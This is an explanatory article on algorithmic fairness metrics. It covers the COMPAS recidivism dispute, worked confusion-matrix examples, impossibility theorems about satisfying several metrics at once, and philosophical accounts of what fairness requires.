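# Removing bias from algorithms without an agreed definition of fairness

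## What a fairness metric measures and why the choice matters

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer programs that score, rank or select people do so fairly, and of how to fix those that do not. Banks use such programs to assess loan applicants, employers use them to sift résumés, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. Most are built with machine learning. Engineers gather records of past cases, each with a label (the recorded outcome that the program is meant to predict, such as "repaid" or "defaulted"), and a computer searches for the formula that best predicts the labels. Nobody writes the formula by hand, and it can disadvantage one group without anyone intending it.

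A fairness metric is a number that compares how a program treats two or more groups. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. When a metric shows a gap, engineers can change the data, the training or the outputs to narrow it, which is called debiasing. But they have dozens of metrics to choose from, and one program can pass some and fail others. This became clear to researchers through an argument that began in 2016 over a score that American courts used.

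### The COMPAS dispute

The company Northpointe sold courts a program, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Race is not one of its inputs. Broward County, Florida, used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014, matched them by name and date of birth to later court and jail records, and looked for new arrests within two years. They treated any score above "low" (5 or more) as a prediction of reoffending.

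ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported results for 7,214 defendants and found that the algorithm's errors favoured white defendants over Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

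Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias on the grounds that a score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those with a higher-risk score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could draw roughly the same conclusion from the score whatever the defendant's race. Black defendants in the sample were also rearrested more often overall (51% against 39%), and the company held that the gap in errors was, in words ProPublica quoted, "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different scores.

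Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course book, describes ProPublica's and Northpointe's claims as both correct on the same data. Both sides started from the same counts. COMPAS gave a higher-risk score to 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants who then had no new arrest. ProPublica divided those counts by everyone in each group with no new arrest, and on that measure Black defendants fared nearly twice as badly, at 45% (805 of 1,795) compared with 23% (349 of 1,488). Northpointe preferred to divide by everyone in each group with a higher-risk score, and on that measure Black defendants fared slightly better, at 37% (805 of 2,174) compared with 41% (349 of 854).

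The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone who does not have the predicted outcome, flagged or not. This denominator is easy to confuse with the number of people flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as wrong flags divided by all flags, which is actually Northpointe's measure. ProPublica made a similar mistake in its reply to Northpointe when it wrote that 45% of the Black defendants *rated higher risk* were misclassified.

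Which of the two fractions matters depends largely on a person's role in the case. A judge knows the score and wants to know whether the defendant will reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the same system might therefore be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

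ProPublica's data also contained a mistake that took three years to come to light. Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the reporters should have dropped everyone whom the county scored too late for a full two-year follow-up, but they dropped only those who had not reoffended and kept 998 who had. Correcting this lowers the reoffending rate in the whole sample from 45.1% to 36.2%, and it lowers the share of higher-risk scores that proved right to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they count only people who did not reoffend, whom the mistake did not affect. So ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's more or less holds too, though a higher-risk score now looks much less informative for everyone.

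The measured disparity also depends on the cut-off score. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged, up from about twice as likely with a lower cut-off.

### The metrics in a worked example

An invented example makes the metrics easier to tell apart. A tax office uses a tool to flag returns for inspection. Its taxpayers fall into two groups, A and B, with 1,000 returns each. Group A filed 500 faulty returns. The tool flags 500 of the group's returns, and 300 of those are faulty. Group B filed 200 faulty returns. The tool flags 200 of the group's returns, and 120 of those are faulty. Inspectors then check all 2,000 returns, so the office knows which ones are faulty.

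Every return now falls into one of four cells, and the table of those cells is the tool's confusion matrix.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged (true positives, TP) | 300 | 120 |
| Sound but flagged (false positives, FP) | 200 | 80 |
| Faulty but not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 200 | 80 |
| Sound and not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 300 | 720 |

All the common group metrics are fractions of these counts.

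| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share of returns that are faulty) | (TP+FN) / all | 50% | 20% |
| Flagging rate | (TP+FP) / all | 50% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are right | TP / (TP+FP) | 60% | 60% |
| True positive rate (share of faults caught) | TP / (TP+FN) | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate (share of faults missed) | FN / (TP+FN) | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP+TN) | 40% | 10% |
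| Share of unflagged returns that are faulty | FN / (FN+TN) | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy | (TP+TN) / all | 60% | 84% |

The tool satisfies *predictive parity* because 60% of its flags are correct in each group. This was Northpointe's main defence. The tool also catches the same share of faults in both groups. An inspector checking the flagged cases would notice no difference between A and B.

In both groups, two of every five filers the tool flags are honest. But it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 honest filers in group A and only 80 of the 800 in group B, so an honest filer in group A is four times as likely to face an inspection as one in group B. *Equalized odds* requires both the false positive rates and the true positive rates to be equal across groups, and the tool fails it because the false positive rates differ.

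*Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, holds when the tool flags each group at the same rate. Here the rates are 50% and 20%, so it fails. A defender of the tool could point out that the groups file faulty returns at exactly those rates. But statistical parity takes no account of who deserved a flag, so it can also hold when a tool is much less accurate for one group. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Procaccia and de Raaij, 2026), gives the example of a program that satisfies it while being right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. The tax office could also satisfy it by flagging 350 returns in each group, choosing them carefully in A and at random in B.

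Many programs produce a score and leave the decision to someone else. The usual metric for these is *calibration within groups*, which means that in every group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Suppose the tool scores every flagged return at 60% and every unflagged return at 22%. The 22% is about right for both groups combined, since 280 of the 1,300 unflagged returns are faulty. But it is badly off within each group, because the real risk is 40% in A and 10% in B. The tool could fix this by scoring unflagged returns at 40% in A and 10% in B, if it is allowed to use group membership or something that tracks it. Every score would then be accurate in each group that receives it, but the flags would not change, and neither would the false positive rates of 40% and 10%.

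*Individual fairness* compares people rather than groups. It requires that people who are alike in the relevant respects get similar results. Procaccia and de Raaij write it as D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y). Here d(x, y) is how much two people x and y differ, M(x) and M(y) are the probabilities with which the program gives each of them the possible outcomes, and D is the distance between those two sets of probabilities. For example, two nearly identical tax returns must have nearly identical chances of inspection. A confusion matrix can't show whether this holds, because it only counts the returns in each cell and doesn't show which returns they are. Whether it holds also depends on d, so someone has to decide which differences between taxpayers count and how much, which may be no easier than deciding what is fair.

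The choice of metric determines how an engineer would remove bias from the tax tool, and therefore whose returns get inspected. Under predictive parity, the engineer would change nothing. Under statistical parity, with enough inspectors for the same 700 returns, the tool would flag 350 in each group, which means 150 fewer in A and 150 more in B. Equal false positive rates would require cutting the wrong flags in A from 200 to 50, letting those in B rise from 80 to 320, or settling somewhere in between. The engineer can't always satisfy every metric at once, since researchers proved soon after the COMPAS story that some of them conflict whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

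### Two senses of "bias"

Northpointe called its scoring rules unbiased and ProPublica found them biased, and they did not quite mean the same thing by the word.

To a statistician, an estimate is biased if it is off in one direction on average. If the tax tool put the average risk of a fault in group A's returns at 60% when half of them are faulty, it would be biased in this sense, and anyone with the records could confirm it. In the other sense, a system is biased if it puts a group at a disadvantage without good enough justification. Counts can support this charge of injustice, but they cannot establish it alone, because somebody has to judge the justification.

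Statistical bias and injustice can each occur without the other. A tool that overestimates faults by the same amount in every group is statistically biased but may not wrong any group relative to another. Conversely, the tool might estimate group A's risk perfectly, but A's returns might be faulty so often because the tax office gives people in A's line of work a form that hardly anyone can follow. Inspecting A's honest filers more often would then rest on accurate numbers but could still be unjust.

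Fairness is harder to measure when the labels are inaccurate. COMPAS's users care about crime, but the records show arrests. Kearns and Roth point out in *Ethical Algorithm Design* that if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest rates there will overstate the crime rate, and a program trained on arrests will reproduce the distortion. Its scores could be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still be wrong about offending. This problem affects every number used by either side in the COMPAS dispute. The tax example avoids it only by assuming we know who is honest. A real tax office inspects mostly what it flags, so it would know how many of its flags were right but have very little idea of its false positive rate, which requires a count of the honest people it did not flag.

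In practice, debiasing an algorithm means improving its score on a fairness metric, which may or may not make the system more just. Engineers can intervene at three points. Before training, they can alter the data, for example by giving more weight to records from an underrepresented group. During training, they can add a fairness term to the objective, which narrows the gap between groups at some loss of accuracy. After training, they can leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

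### An art or a science

Aileen Nielsen, a data scientist who has taught law and technology at ETH Zurich, told an audience at the information company Thomson Reuters that "fairness remains an art". The journalist Tad Simons reports her reasons in *Addressing issues of fairness and bias in AI*. Some debiasing methods may introduce new discrimination, and none has a guaranteed limit on how much it will reduce accuracy. She also counted at least 25 definitions of fairness and noted that most methods achieve only one of them. Better testing could in principle make the methods more predictable, but it would not reduce the number of definitions. Nielsen's 2021 handbook for engineers, O'Reilly's *Practical Fairness*, also says that fairness has no one-size-fits-all solution, and that most industries at the time had not yet developed best practices for even the basic problems.

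In their 2019 book *The Ethical Algorithm*, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that a program built only to find the most accurate formula will harm one group if doing so makes it even slightly more accurate. Good intentions do not help much, and neither does hiding race or sex from the program, since other data usually reveal them. They argue that it does help to state the goal exactly and make the program meet it. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, they compare the result to a knob. The designer specifies which group needs protection and what counts as harm to it, sets the permitted gap at zero, 1% or 10%, and sees how much each setting increases errors.

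Lenders and auditors can already use some fairness metrics. According to Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, a lender can require that the rate of false loan rejections for disabled Hispanic women over 55 be no higher than the rate for everyone, and an auditor can check for equal false positive rates without seeing the program's code.

Kearns and Roth hoped that fairness research would follow the example of privacy research. For years companies "anonymized" records by deleting names, and researchers identified people anyway by combining datasets. In 2006 a group of computer scientists proposed differential privacy, a guarantee that nobody can tell much better than by guessing whether a given person's data went into a published result. This gave the field a definition to build on, and Google, Apple and the US Census Bureau adopted it. But in 2020 Kearns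 and Roth called the study of fairness "nascent", acknowledged that its researchers did not broadly agree on definitions, and expected the work to take decades. Six years later Procaccia and de Raaij were teaching Harvard students that, in contrast to differential privacy, fairness had dozens of proposed definitions and researchers had converged on none of them. They taught that this lack of consensus was slowing the use of fairness methods.

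The disagreement with Nielsen is narrower than the slogans suggest. Kearns and Roth claim a science of what follows once someone has chosen a definition, not of the choice itself. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, Kearns says that whom to protect, and why, are questions outside the boundaries of science. He and Roth also co-wrote, with others, a paper on criminal risk scores that calls the trade-offs "matters of values and law" and leaves them to stakeholders, as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *What is "Fair"?* After three years working on the problem at Amazon's cloud business, Roth and Kearns (2023) wrote in *Responsible AI in the Wild* that the definitions and algorithms they had brought from academia were relevant but only one component of the job.

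Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, doubts that a better definition would help much. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people for crimes that a formula predicts they will commit. He sees fairness metrics as at best diagnostics, which can alert people to a discriminatory system but should never become targets. He also argues that no neutral expert can say how strongly to correct a disparity, because the question is political. The argument is persuasive about what metrics leave out, but it doesn't make them unnecessary, because courts, tax offices and employers still use these tools and someone has to decide whether the false positive rates of 40% and 10%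 are acceptable.

Whether debiasing is an art or a science is too vague to settle as it stands, but three tests make it more definite. In a settled science of debiasing:

- Researchers would agree on what to measure, if not everywhere then at least within a given use such as lending or tax inspection.
- The methods would have predictable effects on new data. An engineer who equalized false positive rates on last year's returns could say in advance how far apart they would be on next year's, and how many more faults the office would miss.
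- There would be a rule for choosing among metrics that competent people would apply alike.

It would be unreasonable for the last of these tests to demand that a science dictate values. Differential privacy, for example, leaves open how much accuracy to give up for how much privacy, and Census Bureau officials argued about that with the people who use their data. A fair version of the test is whether two competent analysts would pick the same metric if they were given the same tool, the same facts about its use and the same statement of what the tax office cares about.

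## What the mathematics proves about satisfying several metrics at once

In both groups, 60% of the tax tool's flags are correct and it catches 60% of the faults, but it wrongly flags 40% of honest filers in group A and only 10% in group B. With these base rates, any tool that matched the groups on the first two measures and still made some wrong flags would have the same fourfold gap, because the false positive rate follows arithmetically from the base rate, the share of flags that are correct and the share of faults caught. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived the formula for this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), in response to the COMPAS dispute.

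### The identity

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p (the base rate) have the outcome. Let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flags that are right. The group contains p × N people with the outcome, and the tool flags a share TPR of them:

TP = TPR × p × N

It contains (1 − p) × N people without the outcome, and the tool wrongly flags a share FPR of them:

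FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N

A share PPV of the flags are right and a share 1 − PPV are wrong, so FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two counts into this ratio cancels N, and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4. For group B it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1. The entire fourfold gap comes from p/(1 − p), the only factor that differs between the groups, which is 1 in A and 1/4 in B.

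Now suppose the tax office requires the tool to match group A's error rates in group B. The tool must still catch 60% of B's 200 faulty returns, which is 120, but it must also flag 40% of B's 800 sound ones, which is 320. A flag in B is then right 27% of the time (120 of 440), compared with 60% in A. The tool now satisfies equalized odds but no longer satisfies predictive parity. The office also sends inspectors to 240 more honest filers in B than before, and to no fewer in A.

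The same arithmetic explains much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. The reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so p/(1 − p) was about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The observed ratio of false positive rates was higher, at 1.9, mostly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended (72% against 52% for white defendants).

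Chouldechova also considered a court that gives everyone with a high-risk score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the two groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. At COMPAS's rates, if the maximum were 12 months longer than the minimum, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months more than their white counterparts. If a high score brought help instead of punishment, their higher false positive rate might be an advantage.

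### The theorem about scores

The identity covers yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

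They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

A short proof needs only averages. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so in each group

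p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to p × (1 − x + y) = y. Two different values of p can both satisfy this only if 1 − x + y = 0, that is, if x is larger than y by exactly 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so x = 1 and y = 0, and the score never errs.

The tax tool shows the conflict once its scores are calibrated. Every flagged return then scores 60%, while unflagged returns score 40% in A and 10% in B. With these scores, honest filers average 48% in A and 15% in B, and filers of faulty returns average 52% in A and 40% in B.

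Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three but is useless, while a more informative score may still fail one group. The theorem applies however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it covers human judges as much as software, and it holds even when the scorer knows the exact risk for every combination of recorded traits.

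A tool can have different error rates for two groups even when its estimates are exactly right and it applies the same rule to everyone, so a gap doesn't prove that the tool was built badly. Procaccia and de Raaij give the example of a bank that knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and lends to everyone at 75% or above. In the first group, these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and in the second, from 50% to 100%. Among applicants who would have repaid, the bank turns away about 56% in the first group and about 42% in the second.

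### Three families of metrics

*Fairness and machine learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains how the formal criteria relate to each other. Most group metrics belong to one of three families.

| Family | What must be the same in every group | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | How common each score or decision is | Statistical parity |
| Separation | How common each score or decision is among people with the same true outcome | Equalized odds |
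| Sufficiency | How many people with a given score or decision have the outcome | Calibration within groups; predictive parity, which checks only the flags |

When base rates differ, any two families conflict. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove all three cases together.

When base rates differ, a tool can satisfy both independence and separation only if it flags faulty and honest returns at the same rate, which makes it no better than a lottery. A tool's flagging rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the base rate. Separation requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, so their flagging rates differ by (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR). Independence requires this difference to be zero, and with unequal base rates that happens only if TPR = FPR.

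No score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency when the base rate, the share of people with the outcome, differs between two groups. If each score were equally common in both groups and implied the same probability of the outcome in both, the groups would have the same base rate. Even a perfect score violates independence, because it flags each group at its own base rate.

Only a perfect score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency, by the argument about averages above. Flags allow a small exception, because predictive parity is only half of sufficiency. A tool that never flags an honest return and catches 60% of the faulty ones in each group satisfies predictive parity and equalized odds, despite missing the other 40%. Its unflagged returns would still be faulty more often in A (29%) than in B (9%).

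Even when two families of fairness metrics conflict as a whole, parts of them can be satisfied together. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications. Among the applicants, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of the 2,000 young workers would repay on time. The bank can equalize any two of three quantities across the groups and still have a useful tool.

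| What the bank equalizes | TPR (experienced, young) | FPR (experienced, young) | Share preselected (experienced, young) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| TPR and share preselected | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| FPR and share preselected | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |
| All three | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |

The last row is the lottery. The middle rows matter to anyone who checks only statistical parity. Investigators often do this because it doesn't require knowing who would really have repaid, but Bargh and colleagues warn that a bank can pass that check while its error rates differ widely between groups.

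Statistical parity and predictive parity can also both hold. The tax office could flag 250 returns in each group, with 150 of them faulty. It would then catch 30% of the faulty returns in A and 75% of those in B.

The conflict between independence and separation also limits a popular kind of debiasing, in which engineers try to remove all trace of the group from the data so that any model trained on it will be fair. Smola and Smola show that removing enough to guarantee both independence and separation makes the data useless for predicting the outcome.

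### The Pokémon theorem

An office might respond by choosing a few metrics that do not conflict, passing them all, and calling its tool fair. The main theorem of Smola and Smola, which they named after the Pokémon slogan about catching them all, addresses this plan. It shows that however many fairness criteria a tool satisfies, there is another it fails.

Each item on a checklist compares one average between the groups, such as average income or the share of people above a cut-off. Two groups can have the same average income but different spreads. If the checklist also compares spread, the groups may still differ in how many very rich people they contain. A finite list fixes only finitely many averages, but data that can take infinitely many values can vary in infinitely many ways. As long as the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will show a difference. This is true even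 when base rates are equal, where the older theorems do not apply.

Formally, let X be a person's data, with distribution P_A in group A and P_B in group B. A criterion is a function c, and the groups pass it if the average of c(X) is the same in both. Smola and Smola represent each distribution by a vector, μ_A or μ_B, in a space where different distributions always have different vectors. Let δ = μ_A − μ_B. Each criterion corresponds to a direction v, and the difference between the groups' averages is the inner product ⟨v, δ⟩, so the groups pass when v is at right angles to δ.

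Suppose the groups pass criteria v₁ to v_m. Then δ is orthogonal to all of them. Since P_A and P_B differ, δ is not zero, so we can define v* = δ/‖δ‖, which is also orthogonal to every criterion on the list. So v* is a new criterion, and the groups fail it because ⟨v*, δ⟩ = ‖δ‖ > 0.

Two groups can pass a long list of criteria without being identical, so the theorem is not empty. A second group can be constructed by copying the first and changing the frequency of its data in m + 2 separate regions. Passing m criteria and keeping the total probability at 1 imposes m + 1 linear equations on these m + 2 changes, so there is always a nonzero solution, which gives a second group that differs from the first but still passes every criterion.

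Smola and Smola call ‖δ‖ the "residual unfairness", but in the main theorem δ comes from the data about people, not from how the tool treats them. If people in group A live further from their work than people in group B, that adds to the residual unfairness. A tax office that chose returns to audit by lottery would have the same residual unfairness as one that targeted group A. The theorem rules out a finite proof that two populations are alike, and few people would require that of a fair tool.

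Smola and Smola largely concede this, writing that whether a difference matters depends on the application and that a finite list can certify a limited class of criteria. For a tool's outputs, the list can be quite short. A tax return is either flagged or not, so comparing TPR and FPR across groups fully determines whether separation holds. COMPAS has ten possible scores, so nine comparisons would determine whether independence holds. The theorem does support the more modest warning that passing a checklist is evidence only about the items on it.

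They also say the theorem explains a much older stalemate. In the 1960s and 1970s, test researchers proposed rival definitions of a fair exam or hiring test and found that a test could not in general meet them all. Robert Thorndike and Richard Darlington published on the question in 1971, Nancy Cole in 1973, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick in 1976. But these researchers were arguing over a handful of definitions that contradict each other, and the conflict between families of definitions is enough to explain their stalemate without an endless list of definitions.

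According to Chouldechova, calibration became one of the testing profession's widely accepted standards, and testers describe a calibrated test as free from "predictive bias". Some of ProPublica's critics later applied the same standard to COMPAS. So a field can agree on a measure for one kind of use, but the testers chose calibration by convention, and the theorems gave them no reason to prefer it to other measures.

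### How much room approximation leaves

The theorems are strictest about exact equality, which few offices need. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score which nearly meets their three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions, but how close depends on the numbers. Smola and Smola give an exact formula for calibrated scores. In it, s is one group's average score for people with the outcome minus its average score for people without it. The remaining gap in scores between the groups, taken as a weighted average over people with and without the outcome, equals the base-rate gap times (1 − s). In group A of the tax example, s is only 0.04, so a base-rate gap of 30 points leaves a score gap of 29 points. If the base rates were 5 points apart, even a score this poor would leave a gap of less than 5 points.

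Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the impossibility theorem matters much less in practice than researchers had assumed if small differences between groups are allowed. They counted, on a grid of whole percentages, the combinations of base rates and error rates for which false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV all agree between two groups. When the metrics had to match exactly, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. Allowing a difference of 10 percentage points raised the count to 199,314. With a 5-point tolerance, it was generally possible to satisfy all three metrics when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20.

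They then tried real data from five sources, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and the US census. For each of 32 pairings of an outcome with a protected attribute, a program looked for a set of people to select that would satisfy all three metrics within a small margin. It found one for at least one selection size in all but three pairings. Whether a solution existed depended on more than the size of the base-rate gap. The program found none for one Ukrainian exam with outcome rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, but many for a census task on travel times where the gap between racial groups was 21 points. The identity suggests why. It depends on p/(1 − p), and a gap of a given size makes the smallest proportional difference to that ratio when both base rates are near 50%.

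These results deserve less weight because the program knew everyone's true outcome when it made its selections. It showed that a fair selection exists, not that a model could find one from the information available beforehand. Bell and colleagues leave the search for such models to future work.

The other reason is that they measure tolerance in percentage points. Suppose the tax tool caught only 10% of the faults in each group, with 60% of its flags still right. Its false positive rates would be 6.7% in A and 1.7% in B. These rates are within 5 points of each other, but an honest filer in A is still four times as likely to be inspected as one in B. Bell and colleagues found that selecting fewer people makes it easier to satisfy all three metrics, and part of this may be because small rates cannot be many points apart. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios because a small difference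 in points can hide a disproportionate harm when the rates are low. But a ratio can make a trivial difference look large, so people also have to choose the unit of tolerance.

Equalizing even a single metric can mean making more errors than necessary for one group. If the best possible tool still misjudges 40% of group A's returns, equal accuracy requires misjudging at least 40% of group B's as well, however easy B's returns are to judge.

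Later methods try to find the workable region automatically. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a procedure that takes an engineer's tolerances for several metrics and either certifies that a solution exists or reports how far the tolerances would have to loosen together. The procedure does not choose which metric to relax, because that depends on the application. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) instead require the scores to be calibrated, but require equal error rates only of the decisions based on them. Both requirements can be met because they apply to different things, but the decisions still satisfy the identity, so their PPV will differ between groups.

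Smola and Smola also draw the trade-off as a curve between fairness and predictive signal, which for a yes-or-no tool is TPR − FPR. Let ε be the gap in flagging rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. Then in each group

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

If both groups have group A's 60% TPR and 40% FPR, then ρ is zero, the signal is 0.2 and the flagging rates are 6 percentage points apart (50% and 44%). The office could halve that gap by leaving a random half of returns uninspected, regardless of the tool's flags, but this would also halve the signal. No tool with equalized odds can reduce the gap between these groups without reducing the signal by the same proportion.

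On income data and COMPAS data, Smola and Smola found that most of the scrubbing methods they tried did much worse than this limit. They also computed the best rule with exactly equal error rates. In all 30 of their runs, the group that was harder to predict lost no accuracy under this rule, and any loss was in the group that was easier to predict.

Another way to satisfy several metrics at once is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers settings where people adjust their behaviour to the penalty. If the tax office raised fines in group A until only 20% of its returns were faulty, matching group B's base rate, the tool could have both predictive parity and equalized odds. But the same flag would then cost a taxpayer more in A than in B. Penn and Patty note that unequal consequences already exist, since governments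 scale some fines and benefits to income. The method works only where people can choose the outcome, so it is of little use for predicting illness.

### What a theorem cannot settle

These theorems prove that the criteria conflict without establishing that any one of them is fairness. Penn and Patty compare the problem to asking a statistician whether a false alarm is worse than a miss, which nobody can answer without knowing how each would affect people. The theorems also take the labels as given. Where arrests are a distorted record of crime, the distortion may cause part of the difference in base rates, and therefore part of the conflict.

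In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Ben Green and Lily Hu argue that machine learning is badly equipped for political and ethical questions because it treats fairness as a matter of statistical metrics and historical data as a neutral picture of the world. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Green adds that an algorithm can meet the mathematical standards and still worsen oppression. He sees the impossibility result as a reason to reform the method rather than as a limit on justice.

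The objection is a fair criticism of some readers of the theorems, but not really of the people who proved them. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to resolve conflicts between definitions. Rejecting the metrics also doesn't remove the conflict. A campaigner who has never heard of equalized odds may demand that honest people in both groups run the same risk of inspection, and that inspectors have equally good grounds for suspicion in both. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a tax office with an imperfect tool cannot meet both demands, and it is better for the office to know this before it promises to do so.

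## What philosophers argue fairness requires

Many accounts of fairness start from the maxim "treat like cases alike", and both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to it. ProPublica can argue that a Black and a white defendant, neither of whom will reoffend, are alike in what they will do, so they should have the same chance of a bad score. Northpointe can argue that two defendants who both score 7 are alike in what the court has been told about them, so the score should imply the same chance of reoffending for both. The maxim does not specify which similarity matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much of the confusion in the field to this gap, because scholars often call an algorithm fair or unfair without explaining what they think fairness requires.

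Philosophers have mostly tried to define fairness in two ways. On the evidential view, a fair score is equally good evidence about people in every group. On the equal-care view, fairness depends on whether the people who build and use the score take mistakes about one group as seriously as mistakes about another.

### The evidential view

A thought experiment about coins has shaped much of this debate. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines that everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins differ in how likely they are to land heads, and each has its true chance printed on a label. Everyone then goes, again at random, to room A or room B. To predict whose coins will land heads, an algorithm reads each label, uses the chance as that person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

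Nobody seems to have reason to complain. The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact about each person, and no other method can be expected to predict as well. But suppose each room holds 20 people, with the coins shown below, and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
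| Base rate (share landing heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 31% | 48% |

These gaps arise because most of room A's coins are easy to predict, while room B's have nearly even odds. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not make any of the gaps unavoidable.

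A single case of a perfectly fair algorithm violating a criterion shows that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. Hedden considers eleven criteria from the literature, and his coin example rules out all of them except calibration within groups. The ten it rules out include equal false positive rates, which ProPublica relied on, and predictive parity, which was Northpointe's main defence.

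Calibration survives the example, but the example could never have counted against it, because the algorithm copies each person's true chance from a label and its scores are therefore calibrated by construction. Hedden acknowledges this and gives a separate argument for calibration. If a score of 60% went with a 60% chance of heads in one room and a 40% chance in the other, anyone using the score would have to read it differently depending on the room. To him, this seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

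He concludes only that calibration may be necessary, and doubts that it is sufficient. If the tax office scored every return at its group's base rate, the scores would be calibrated within groups but would ignore everything else the office knew about each filer.

An obvious objection is that the rooms in Hedden's example are unlike races. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that whole societies have been organized around race and gender, so that the same people lose out in employment, education, credit and housing. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply to Hedden by Eleonora Viganò and three colleagues as holding that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

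Hedden accepts that his case is unrealistic and offers a second version. It can use any calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults in a society where past injustice has shaped people's finances, and it assigns the borrowers to two rooms at random. The error rates may well differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room. This is a good reply to the view that unequal error rates are unfair between any two groups. It is a much weaker reply to the view that they are unfair between groups with a history of mistreatment, because groups formed at random have no such history.

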